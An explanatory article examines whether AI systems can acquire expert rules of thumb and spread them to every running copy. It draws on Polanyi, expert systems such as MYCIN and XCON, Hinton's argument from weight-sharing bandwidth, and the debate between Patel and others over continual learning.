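# Whether AI systems can learn experts' rules of thumb and spread them quickly to every copy

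## What expert heuristics are and where an AI system can store them

An expert heuristic is a rule of thumb, learned from experience, that an expert uses to decide what to look for, try or rule out first. Mechanics, nurses, auditors and programmers all use such rules, though few of them could write down a complete list. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began trying to put such knowledge into programs in the 1960s. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, have renewed interest in this because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of one model at the same time. A rule that one copy learned might, in principle, be available to all the others, whereas a human expert has to teach each apprentice separately.

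In an invented example, a software company has an AI agent (a language model with tools for looking up and changing records) that answers support requests. When customers report failed payments, the usual fix is to reset the account. After several such requests, the agent learns that when payments fail only for customers who recently changed country, it should check the tax profile before resetting the account.

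This lesson is a heuristic that settles one choice, what to check first, and it may turn out wrong, since the customer's card may simply have expired. It differs from a fact, because somebody could know for years that a tax profile contains a country without thinking of it when a payment fails. It also differs from a full procedure, like the list of steps for resetting an account, and from raw reasoning ability. A clever newcomer with access to the payment logs could work out the tax explanation from scratch, perhaps in an afternoon, whereas somebody with the heuristic would check the tax profile in the first minute. *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 chapter by the builders of an early medical program, similarly lists definitions, relations, specialised facts, algorithms, strategies and heuristics as separate parts of expertise. It assigns heuristics to problems that have no mathematical algorithm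 or only an inefficient one.

### Tacit knowledge

Many expert heuristics are hard to write down because the expert does not hold them as words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic account. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to say how, and who may even have an entirely wrong idea of how he does it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or an illness, while relying on many particulars that he does not attend to. Shifting attention to the particulars spoils the performance. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), a reissue of a later Polanyi book, summarizes the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is knowledge that a person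 uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

His examples come close to professional work. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but a medical student has to learn to apply the list at the bedside, under a teacher. The British police of his day had witnesses build a likeness of a suspect by choosing from a file of 550 facial features. The composite served only as one clue among others, though the same witness might pick out the man at once in a line-up.

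Polanyi argued that teaching a skill always leaves a gap, which pupils close by their own intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not say. But he did not think that tacit knowledge must stay tacit forever. In one experiment he described, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when the experimenters asked. Polanyi noted that the right syllables are easy enough to observe once somebody has identified them.

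Outsiders therefore have to find out case by case how much of an expert's tacit knowledge they can draw out, and neonatal nursing is an encouraging case. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount the work of Crandall and Getchell-Reiter with intensive-care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. By taking them through specific incidents one at a time, the researchers got a good part of this knowledge onto paper as a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study with nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training programme based on them, which spread widely through the profession.

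### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Learning an expert's rule is of little use if the rule is bad. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying its successes among fire commanders and other practitioners. They wrote their joint article to work out when intuition succeeds and when it fails. They adopted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory.

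So the environment has to be regular enough to supply valid cues, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn them, which in practice means long experience with good feedback. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and a commander who has attended many fires has had the chance to learn them. A stock trader has less to learn from, because any public information that predicted the price would already be reflected in it. Long-range political events are also too irregular to supply valid cues, and the experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

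In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true. His record would have looked good, and he would have felt confident. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is not a reliable guide, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. A person's profession is not always a reliable guide either. A review by James Shanteau, which they discuss, found real expertise among livestock judges and test pilots and poor performance among stockbrokers and personnel selectors, while nurses, physicians and auditors showed both, depending on the task.

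In Kahneman's tradition, "heuristic" usually means a mental shortcut that doesn't rely on specific experience, such as guessing a student's university grades from the age at which she learned to read. An expert heuristic, by contrast, comes from experience with a particular kind of case, and its quality depends on the quality of that experience.

The support agent's lesson can fail on either condition. Billing software follows fixed rules, so the environment is probably regular. Feedback is the more likely problem. If the agent closes each request without finding out whether the next payment went through, it can't tell a good remedy from a useless one. And if it corrects the tax profile and resets the account in the same visit, every success will seem to confirm the tax explanation, even when the reset alone fixed the problem.

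### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems were the first large attempt to put expert heuristics into machines. These programs solve problems in a narrow field by applying rules gathered from interviews with specialists, most often in the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed in the 1970s, advised on infectious diseases. One of its rules was that if an organism from the blood is rod-shaped, gram-negative and anaerobic, and probably entered through the gut, then it is likely to be a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9.

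A go-between, the knowledge engineer, got such rules out of the specialist in a loop of six steps that *Knowledge Engineering* sets out:

1. The expert says which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the rule base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases, to see whether anything has broken.
4. If something has, the two discuss it and start again.
5. Otherwise the expert tries the program on new cases until problems appear.
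6. They stop when a substantial number of new cases has gone through without trouble.

The builders of MYCIN thought this framework simple and effective, but they also named the time it took as a key problem in building expert systems. The engineer knew far less about medicine than the doctor, and the words specialists use to explain things to novices are often too coarse for a program that has to perform well. The team had also expected that experts could write each new rule without considering the other rules or how the program combined them. Some experts had to consider both, largely because it is hard to say how certain a conclusion is without comparing it to similar ones. The same research group had already found, while working on an earlier chemistry program called DENDRAL, that getting specialist knowledge into the program was the bottleneck, and the field came to call this the knowledge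 acquisition bottleneck.

XCON, first named R1, illustrates the bottleneck. It checked customers' orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out how to fit the parts together. McDermott (1981) recalls in *The Formative Years* that a first version with about 250 rules took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He then ran orders through the program, showed DEC's configuration experts the results and asked what was wrong. Each time an expert pointed out a mistake, they also gave several other rules they associated with the same situation. Within five months the program had about 750 rules, because special situations had needed about twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

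The rules were mostly conditions. One that McDermott prints lists eight of them, such as which part is at issue, how many slots are free and where the backplane sits, before any action. The support agent's lesson is a smaller example. Most of the value of "check the tax profile" lies in its condition, "only for customers who recently changed country".

The program worked well at first. In DEC's formal test it made 12 mistakes on 50 orders, all of them easy to fix, and McDermott found that adding a rule was straightforward once he had got it out of an expert. Keeping the rules current was harder. Polit (1984), who wrote *R1 And Beyond* from inside DEC, judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because experts keep learning and a program that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. DEC's own engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon University,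 before they could take over XCON. By then it had about 1,000 rules. After seven years it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year.

Experts' rules of thumb can also be inferred from records of their decisions, not only from interviews. Kahneman and Klein describe an early example, in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple statistical model that estimated how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models avoided the inconsistency of people, who judge the same case differently on different days. Goldberg didn't need the clinicians to explain anything, but he obtained only a set of numbers for one narrow judgment, which is far less than a clinician's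 whole skill.

### Three places to keep a lesson

Today's language models learn expertise mostly from text, without a knowledge engineer writing rules. How long a new lesson lasts after that, and who benefits from it, depends on where it is stored. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, distinguishes three places: the model's weights, its context window, and storage outside the model.

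The weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets. All instances (running copies) of a version share the same weights, so a lesson stored there reaches every user of that version in every deployment (each product or organisation in which people use the model) and lasts as long as the version does. But using a model does not normally change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (an article from early 2026) explains that developers freeze them at release, and that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on them. Further training can add a lesson, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material. A lesson in the weights is also hard to find again, and *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, describes this kind of memory as harder to inspect and edit than an external store.

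As an intermediate option, developers can leave the model's original weights unchanged and attach a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies adapters as a separate type of memory. Only instances that run with the adapter have the heuristic, so a company could use one for its own support work without changing the model for anyone else.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents somebody has added. According to Transformer, the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro holds about 2 million tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 25 novels. A lesson in the window takes effect at once and needs no training, but it benefits only the instance working on that conversation, and it is lost when the session ends or the text drops out of the window. If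 the support agent works out the tax explanation on a Tuesday morning, an instance that opens a new request that afternoon starts without it.

External files include everything that lasts outside the model's weights. A memory store holds notes that later sessions can read. A skill file is a written package of procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The software around the model, called its harness, also contains standing instructions. A lesson in any of these lasts until somebody changes or deletes it, and people can read and correct it. How far it spreads depends on who has access. A note in one customer's memory store stays with that customer, while an instruction in the harness reaches much further because, as *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) points out, the harness powers all instances of an agent. The post appears on the blog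 of LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, but this claim only describes how such software works.

The model can act on a lesson stored in an external file only after the harness or the agent loads the text into the context window. If the agent doesn't open the right file, or a search of the memory store misses the note, the lesson has no effect on what the system does.

### Acquiring, recording and spreading

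A lesson has to pass through three steps to spread from one instance to all of them, and each step can go wrong independently.

Acquiring the lesson means arriving at it and having good grounds for it. The support agent has to see several failed payments, compare those customers with ones who had no trouble, and check that correcting the tax profile was what helped. Experienced support staff might already know the rule, and then the agent could learn it from their records instead of its own work.

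Recording means storing the lesson where it outlasts the session, in a form another instance can use. The conditions that determine when the lesson applies are the easiest part to lose. "If payments fail, check the tax profile" would send the agent to the wrong place for every expired card, while a note describing one customer's case in full would probably never come up for anyone else. With the neonatal nurses, this step took skilled interviewers. An agent has the advantage of a written log of what it did, though the log may not show which detail mattered.

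Spreading means getting the recorded lesson to other instances and having them use it. If the company adds the tax rule to a skill file that all its support agents load, they could have it from the next request onwards. The rule would reach another company that uses the same model only through a change to the weights or a file that both companies load, and the second company's billing system may have no tax profile to check. If the agent had generalised from three customers whose payments would have recovered anyway, the shared file would spread that mistake to every instance just as quickly.

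## The case that a lesson learned by one copy can reach them all

A skill file contains only what somebody managed to put into words. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, argues that identical copies of an AI model can share what they have learned without words, by exchanging changes to their weights, and that people have no equivalent.

### Hinton's argument from bandwidth

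The argument starts with the contrast Hinton (2023) draws between digital and analog computers that learn, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers need precise manufacture and a lot of energy, but many of them can run exactly the same model, and the model survives the loss of any one machine. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, but what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost with them. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

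Digital copies can skip the imitation. Suppose that *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*, and each works through different data. Copy *i* calculates the change Δᵢ that would help it absorb what it saw. The copies then average these changes, and all of them adopt the result:

new weights = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

The copies are identical again and can repeat the round with fresh data. Developers train large models in much this way, on many machines at once, and Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

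Geoffrey Hinton said in a podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. He puts human speech at about 100 bits a sentence, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. At that rate, a person would need ten billion sentences to pass on as much as one exchange of weights, which would take roughly 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds.

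These figures measure how much data the copies can share, not how much useful knowledge that data carries. The support agent's rule about tax profiles fits into one sentence, so a trillion bits would convey it no better. The extra bandwidth matters for knowledge that nobody can put into a sentence, such as how dozens of faint cues combine in a diagnosis. Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand has met the tax problem, its change enters the average at a thousandth of its strength, so the lesson may have almost no effect until more copies encounter the problem or the developer gives that change more weight.

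In an interview with Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton also says that the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Since a chatbot still knows far more than any person, he infers that it probably has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections. A simpler explanation may be that it has read far more. Models learn very little from each training example, about a millionth as much as a person does, by host Dwarkesh Patel's rough figure in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Thousands of copies that learn slowly can still end up knowing more than anyone if they have enough to read. But a support agent that has seen five failed payments needs a different ability, to learn a lot from a few examples.

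And the averaging happens before release, so the instances that work for customers share nothing in this way.

Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists copyability and the transfer of skills among the ways digital minds could cooperate better than people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program regularly synchronising their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that memories can move directly only between minds that store them in a common format, which identical copies would have but two unrelated systems might not.

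Sotala and Bostrom also expected digital minds to be easier to edit than brains. If somebody could write a lesson straight into a model's weights, the model would need no further training to learn it. There are early signs that this is possible on a small scale. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed a known bug in a small language model by adjusting its weights, which raised that model's score on a popular maths test sixfold. But the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included similar earlier experiments by people.

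### Patel's argument from merged experience

Hinton explains how copies could share experience but says less about where they would get it. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, looks to ordinary paid work. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Copies of one model do many different jobs throughout the economy.
2. Each copy learns on the job, as a human employee does.
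3. The copies merge what they have learned, so each gains from the work of all the others.
4. One model is therefore learning every job at once, and its capability could surge even if researchers found no new algorithms.

Patel calls the outcome "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The gains come from practice, unlike in the more familiar scenario, where AI systems write the code for smarter successors. A model could become as capable as a superintelligence just by doing the work of accountants, editors and lawyers for long enough and remembering all of it.

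He is equally clear that present systems cannot do this, because they do not learn on the job. By June 2025 he had spent, by his estimate, over a hundred hours building small tools out of language models to help produce his podcast. They rewrote transcripts, picked clips and helped to draft essays, and he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they never improved. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. The model then began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He still hired a human for the transcripts. He would take an even bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

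Merging what the copies learn also needs technology that does not yet exist in the form Patel imagines. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents do their work and then send their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model, which trains on all of them in batches. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, concedes that pooling many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set. Patel expects developers to manage it "in due time", but he doesn't say how.

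If copies could learn as employees do, and if developers could merge the results, it seems hard to deny that the combined model would contain more knowledge about work than any person has. How much more is less certain, and Patel expects each additional copy to add less than the ones before it. He also doesn't expect the first laboratory with a working method to dominate the market, since he thinks early versions will be poor and competitors will quickly imitate them.

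Some of Patel's readers think he overstates how far off learning on the job is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, does something similar. He thinks current systems do it worse because they judge their own work unreliably and learn too little from each attempt. He considers both problems matters of degree, and both are improving. He also guesses that something else limits AI on most useful tasks, since coding agents at the time fell short of a programmer given three hours mainly because they were confused or bad at acting on their own.

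### Whether notes and long context windows could be enough

People who expect AI to become very capable disagree about whether this kind of learning has to reach the weights at all. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path that AI progress is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually and thinks that will lead to a new type of AI. In the meantime, he writes in a passage that Transformer quotes, developers who keep scaling their systems will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

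Patel sets out a fuller version of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he attributes it to the laboratories. On this view, a developer pays for inefficient training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The customer needs the model to learn quickly within a session, from the text in its context window, and models have been getting better at this. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window, it could draw on the same experience without any change to its weights.

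A rough calculation makes this more plausible. An employee who took in 150 words a minute for 1,000 working hours would take in nine million words, about six times what fits in Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window. But the calculation counts only words, not what the employee saw, and assumes that a model can use a very full window well.

Patel doubts that it can. He asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, why models tend to get worse as the context window fills up. Amodei said one cause may be that developers train models on shorter texts than customers later supply. Patel takes this as a hint that skill on short tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

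His other objection is that a model that keeps everything in its context has to hold more and more text as it learns from more users, which he does not think can continue indefinitely. People compress what they learn, and he believes the compression helps them generalise. He also considers it wasteful to leave experience out of the weights. By his estimate, 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power goes into running models for users, and almost none of that work currently makes the models better. Yet a laboratory can find out what customers' organisations are like, and which mistakes its model tends to make there, only when the model is in use.

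This last point is strongest for skills that a developer cannot rehearse. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the code, but nobody can rerun an election to find out which decision won it. Patel argues that to become good at politics or at building a company, a model will have to learn from a small amount of messy experience in the world. That is a reason to want models that learn from use, but it doesn't settle whether the lessons have to be in the weights, because a campaign manager's notes also record lessons from scarce experience.

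### The saxophone

Patel's best-known argument against notes is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asks readers to imagine instead that a student tries once, fails, and leaves while somebody writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no instructions would ever be good enough. In the 2026 version on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the students write the notes themselves, and he says even an infinite line of them would never produce one who could play well on the first try. He concludes, "At some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain."

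This is surely right for musical instruments. A player has to adjust her breath, lips and fingers together within a fraction of a second, so she can't stop to read instructions. Much of what she learns is how her own body responds, as it was for Polanyi's cyclist.

The analogy fits the support agent's tax rule much less well. Patel's students have never played, whereas the agent already knows how to read a payment log, look up a customer's country and correct a profile. It is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and reads in a note on her stand that the bandleader slows down before the last chorus. She can use that on her first night. The agent also has time to reread its instructions before every step. A sentence may be enough for readers who already have the skill and only need to know when to use it.

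Many expert heuristics are like this. The neonatal nurses' cues were useful on paper because other nurses already knew how to examine an infant. XCON could apply McDermott's rules because each spelled out its conditions in terms the program could test. But a rule that is easy to state may depend on a skill that is hard to describe. A beginner who has read "Suspect an infection if the infant's colour changes" might still not notice the change.

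Some expertise is almost entirely this noticing. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty. The right answer depends on how that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and building a separate training process for each laboratory's task would not be worthwhile. A written description of a macrophage would probably not help much either. A file of labelled pictures might help, if the model could learn from them in its context window.

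Examples may also help with Patel's essays. He says the model improved after seeing a few paragraphs he had rewritten, so the useful information was in text he could have saved. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, makes this point and suggests giving the model a collection of such rewrites at the start of each session. This would preserve what Patel says he lost overnight, though it would not prove that the model could develop an editor's judgment over six months.

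Mowshowitz is not convinced even by the saxophone example. A model can draw on millions of words of notes, and its users can have the same "student" try again from the same state as often as they like. He is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly, though he accepts that the language model could not do this by itself. The next student would then receive a working program instead of advice on how to play. Similarly, a script in an AI agent's skill file will run the same way for every instance that has the software to run it.

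Patel and Mowshowitz also disagree about a failure that was common with coding agents. When a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, grew long, the software compressed it into a summary. Patel found that the agent would then often undo an improvement to the code that he and the agent had worked hard for, because the summary left out why they had made it. He takes this as evidence that text summaries are a brittle way to store experience. Mowshowitz had run into the same problem and proposed adding a comment next to the code to explain what the optimisation is for, as human programmers do, though he did not yet know whether this would work. But a programmer could have written the missing reason in one line, so the failure is an example of bad note-taking, not of knowledge that is hard to put into words.

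Patel's objection about accumulation is harder to answer in this way. A system can easily use one good note, but with a hundred thousand it has to pick the right ones to fit in the context window. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, says that Claude's memory feature routinely ends an answer with something irrelevant, such as relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. A lesson that comes up in the wrong place is at best a nuisance, and a better model might learn to ignore it. Experiments are needed to test whether selection can keep up as the number of notes grows, and text-based systems such as Meta's and Anthropic's provide some of them.

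### Forecasts

In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, a forecast that gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces to the No Priors podcast. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something other researchers did not.

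The forecast had not come true by late summer 2026, at least for learning in the weights. In August, Pathways AI described continual learning as still "entirely explicit", with the lessons kept in text files outside the weights, and Patel was still discussing what would change "once we have continual learning". In Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, published in May, the researcher Andrew Lampinen reported a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI lags furthest behind people. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he co-founded a company that still has to solve this problem to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

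Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because he never said what would count as satisfying. Someone who accepts written memory, or periodic retraining on users' sessions as the coding company Cursor does, could say that part of it has come true. It has not come true by Patel's standard, which is a model that learns a job as a good employee would. Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as progress, but he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

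Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028 when he replied to Patel's essay of June 2025. He expects AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then to speed up research so much that a method people might have found in 2032 arrives within the same year. In his scenario, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, without any single breakthrough in learning. A growing share of the data comes from the model's own work, and developers replace this clumsy arrangement with a better one only afterwards. Mowshowitz, who published the exchange, was also inclined to bet on an earlier date than Patel's 2032.

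## The case that much expertise cannot be captured or copied

Patel and Kokotajlo both expect AI systems to learn jobs from experience, but they disagree about when. Philosophers and sociologists in an older tradition doubt that a machine can acquire much of what experts know, because that knowledge does not take the form of rules or because it is held by a group rather than by individual experts. More recent critics question how much practice models need and how long the results stay useful.

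### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that experts do not work by following rules. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he describes five stages in which an adult learns a skill. A novice driver follows a rule that anyone can apply, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and he has to learn its sounds from examples because words do not capture them well. A competent driver notices more than he can handle and has to choose a plan so that he knows what to ignore. A proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of position, and he thinks an expert driver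 probably distinguishes a similar number of situations.

In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture that survives as notes, Dreyfus (1998) said that asking experts for rules forces them back to the first or second stage of skill, so the resulting program performs like a beginner. If he is right, the knowledge engineers of the 1970s were asking experts for rules they no longer used. He accepted that MYCIN and DENDRAL worked, but only because their narrow fields needed no common sense. That exception may cover much paid work, including the computer orders that XCON configured. The researchers who interviewed neonatal nurses avoided the problem partly by asking about particular incidents instead of general rules.

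The economist David Autor gave this difficulty its lasting name in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014). To automate a task in the ordinary way, a programmer first has to understand every step of it. Tasks that people perform without knowing how, such as developing a hypothesis or organising a closet, had therefore been hard to automate. But Autor also described how machines could get round the paradox by learning from human examples and inferring the rules people apply without understanding them. Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians had already done this for one small judgment. Autor still called the remaining challenges "immense" and did not predict quick success.

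Dreyfus had accepted much of this reply long before Autor made it. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart gave neural networks a better chance than rule-based programs, because a network can learn a task without any theory of it. But they worried about how a network would generalise, since any two cases are alike in countless ways. A support agent that has seen five failed payments might link them to the customers' recent change of country, or to the fact that all five wrote in on a Monday. People mostly agree about which similarities matter, and in 2002 Dreyfus attributed this to their bodies. He argued that human brains have a common structure, that human bodies determine what people encounter early and often, and that human needs determine what counts as success. He thought a network without a body was overwhelmingly unlikely to see the similarities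 people see.

Language models have probably acquired many of these similarities from text. People write about the world in terms of what matters to them, so a model that learns to predict their words must pick up much of their sense of relevance. It can learn that a change of country affects tax and that Mondays do not. Models learn less this way about things people rarely describe in writing, such as the sound of a straining engine. The match with people's sense of relevance also seems incomplete. A reader who replied to Patel's essay of December 2025 observed that pupils learning calculus tend to make the same few mistakes, so a teacher can warn them, whereas AI models make mistakes that are hard to foresee. Dreyfus would have expected unpredictable mistakes from a learner that generalises differently from people.

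### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, thinks Polanyi's term covers three different things. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls them relational, somatic and collective:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to say how, like balancing on a bicycle.
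- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of its language.

Most skills combine relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to the book's reviewers, that relational knowledge stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. He believes that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee a way to do this for collective knowledge. For example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what other people will accept.

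Collins's earliest published study, from 1974, followed scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser, a case that Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's odd habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept one wire short and its inductance low, but a builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it helped. The explanation was published only later. This was relational knowledge, and it looks a lot like the support agent's tax rule, since one sentence could have conveyed it once somebody knew what to write.

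Collins and Thorne's example of collective knowledge comes from a 2014 study, in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of the physicists called it professionally done, but they chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, its contributors mostly cited one another, and the paper was written in the style of an outdated attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments by talking within small, closed groups, while a language model can read only what those groups write down. They concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from published text, but they doubt that physicists would trust a statistical measure of what is worth reading, because it would also rule out every radical new idea.

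Several reasons on the physicists' list seem fairly easy to check. A model with a search tool could look up the journal and see who cites whom. It would have more trouble deciding when someone with an odd idea deserves a hearing. The physicists gave one to Joe Weber, a respected colleague who claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

The rest of the argument depends on AI systems' lack of access to experts' conversations, which can change. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation, so an AI system that a company allows to read its internal messages already has access to some of it. They can also imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years, though like him it would lack the general training in physics that comes first. They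 consider it dangerous for a model to learn from everybody's talk, because scientists control who takes part in their conversations and the model would have no such boundary.

Collins and Thorne also suspect that sudden improvements on particular kinds of question come from people writing more about them, or from developers correcting the model by hand, rather than from better reasoning. They suggest this explains why later models solved a trick version of the Monty Hall puzzle (a probability problem about a game show) that ChatGPT failed in 2023. This is plausible for a famous puzzle but less convincing as a general explanation, because developers also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, where a model can find a method that nobody has written down.

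### Practice that nobody can repeat

A model can learn by trial and error only if it gets enough trials. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that a field has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable before today's training methods can master it. A task is verifiable if someone can check whether an attempt succeeded. It is grindable if a developer can run large numbers of attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way.

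In programming, agents can practise on identical copies of the code, and the developer can test what they produce. Shopping on a live website is just as easy to verify, since the item either arrives or doesn't, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Patel thinks the difficulty of practising on live sites is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, though he also mentions the shortage of good visual training data and the space that video takes up in the context window. Developers can build clones of Slack or Gmail for agents to practise on, which so far takes a lot of human labour, but he expects rapid progress once models can write faithful clones themselves.

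Lawsuits and new companies, like elections, cannot be rerun, and a lawyer may wait years to learn whether her choices in a case were right. Human lawyers and founders still develop expertise because they learn a lot from each experience, whereas models depend on repetition.

The laboratories hope to overcome this through learning within a session. If that ability carries over well enough from repeatable tasks, an agent placed in Texas politics in 1948 could give Lyndon Johnson advice that was better than his own instincts. Patel calls this an open empirical question. The tax rule is a small example of how this could work, because an agent that already understands billing can work out the rule from a handful of cases.

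Another reader of Patel's December essay answered that a group of AI agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, yet still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. The reader added that this would not work for learning to win a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

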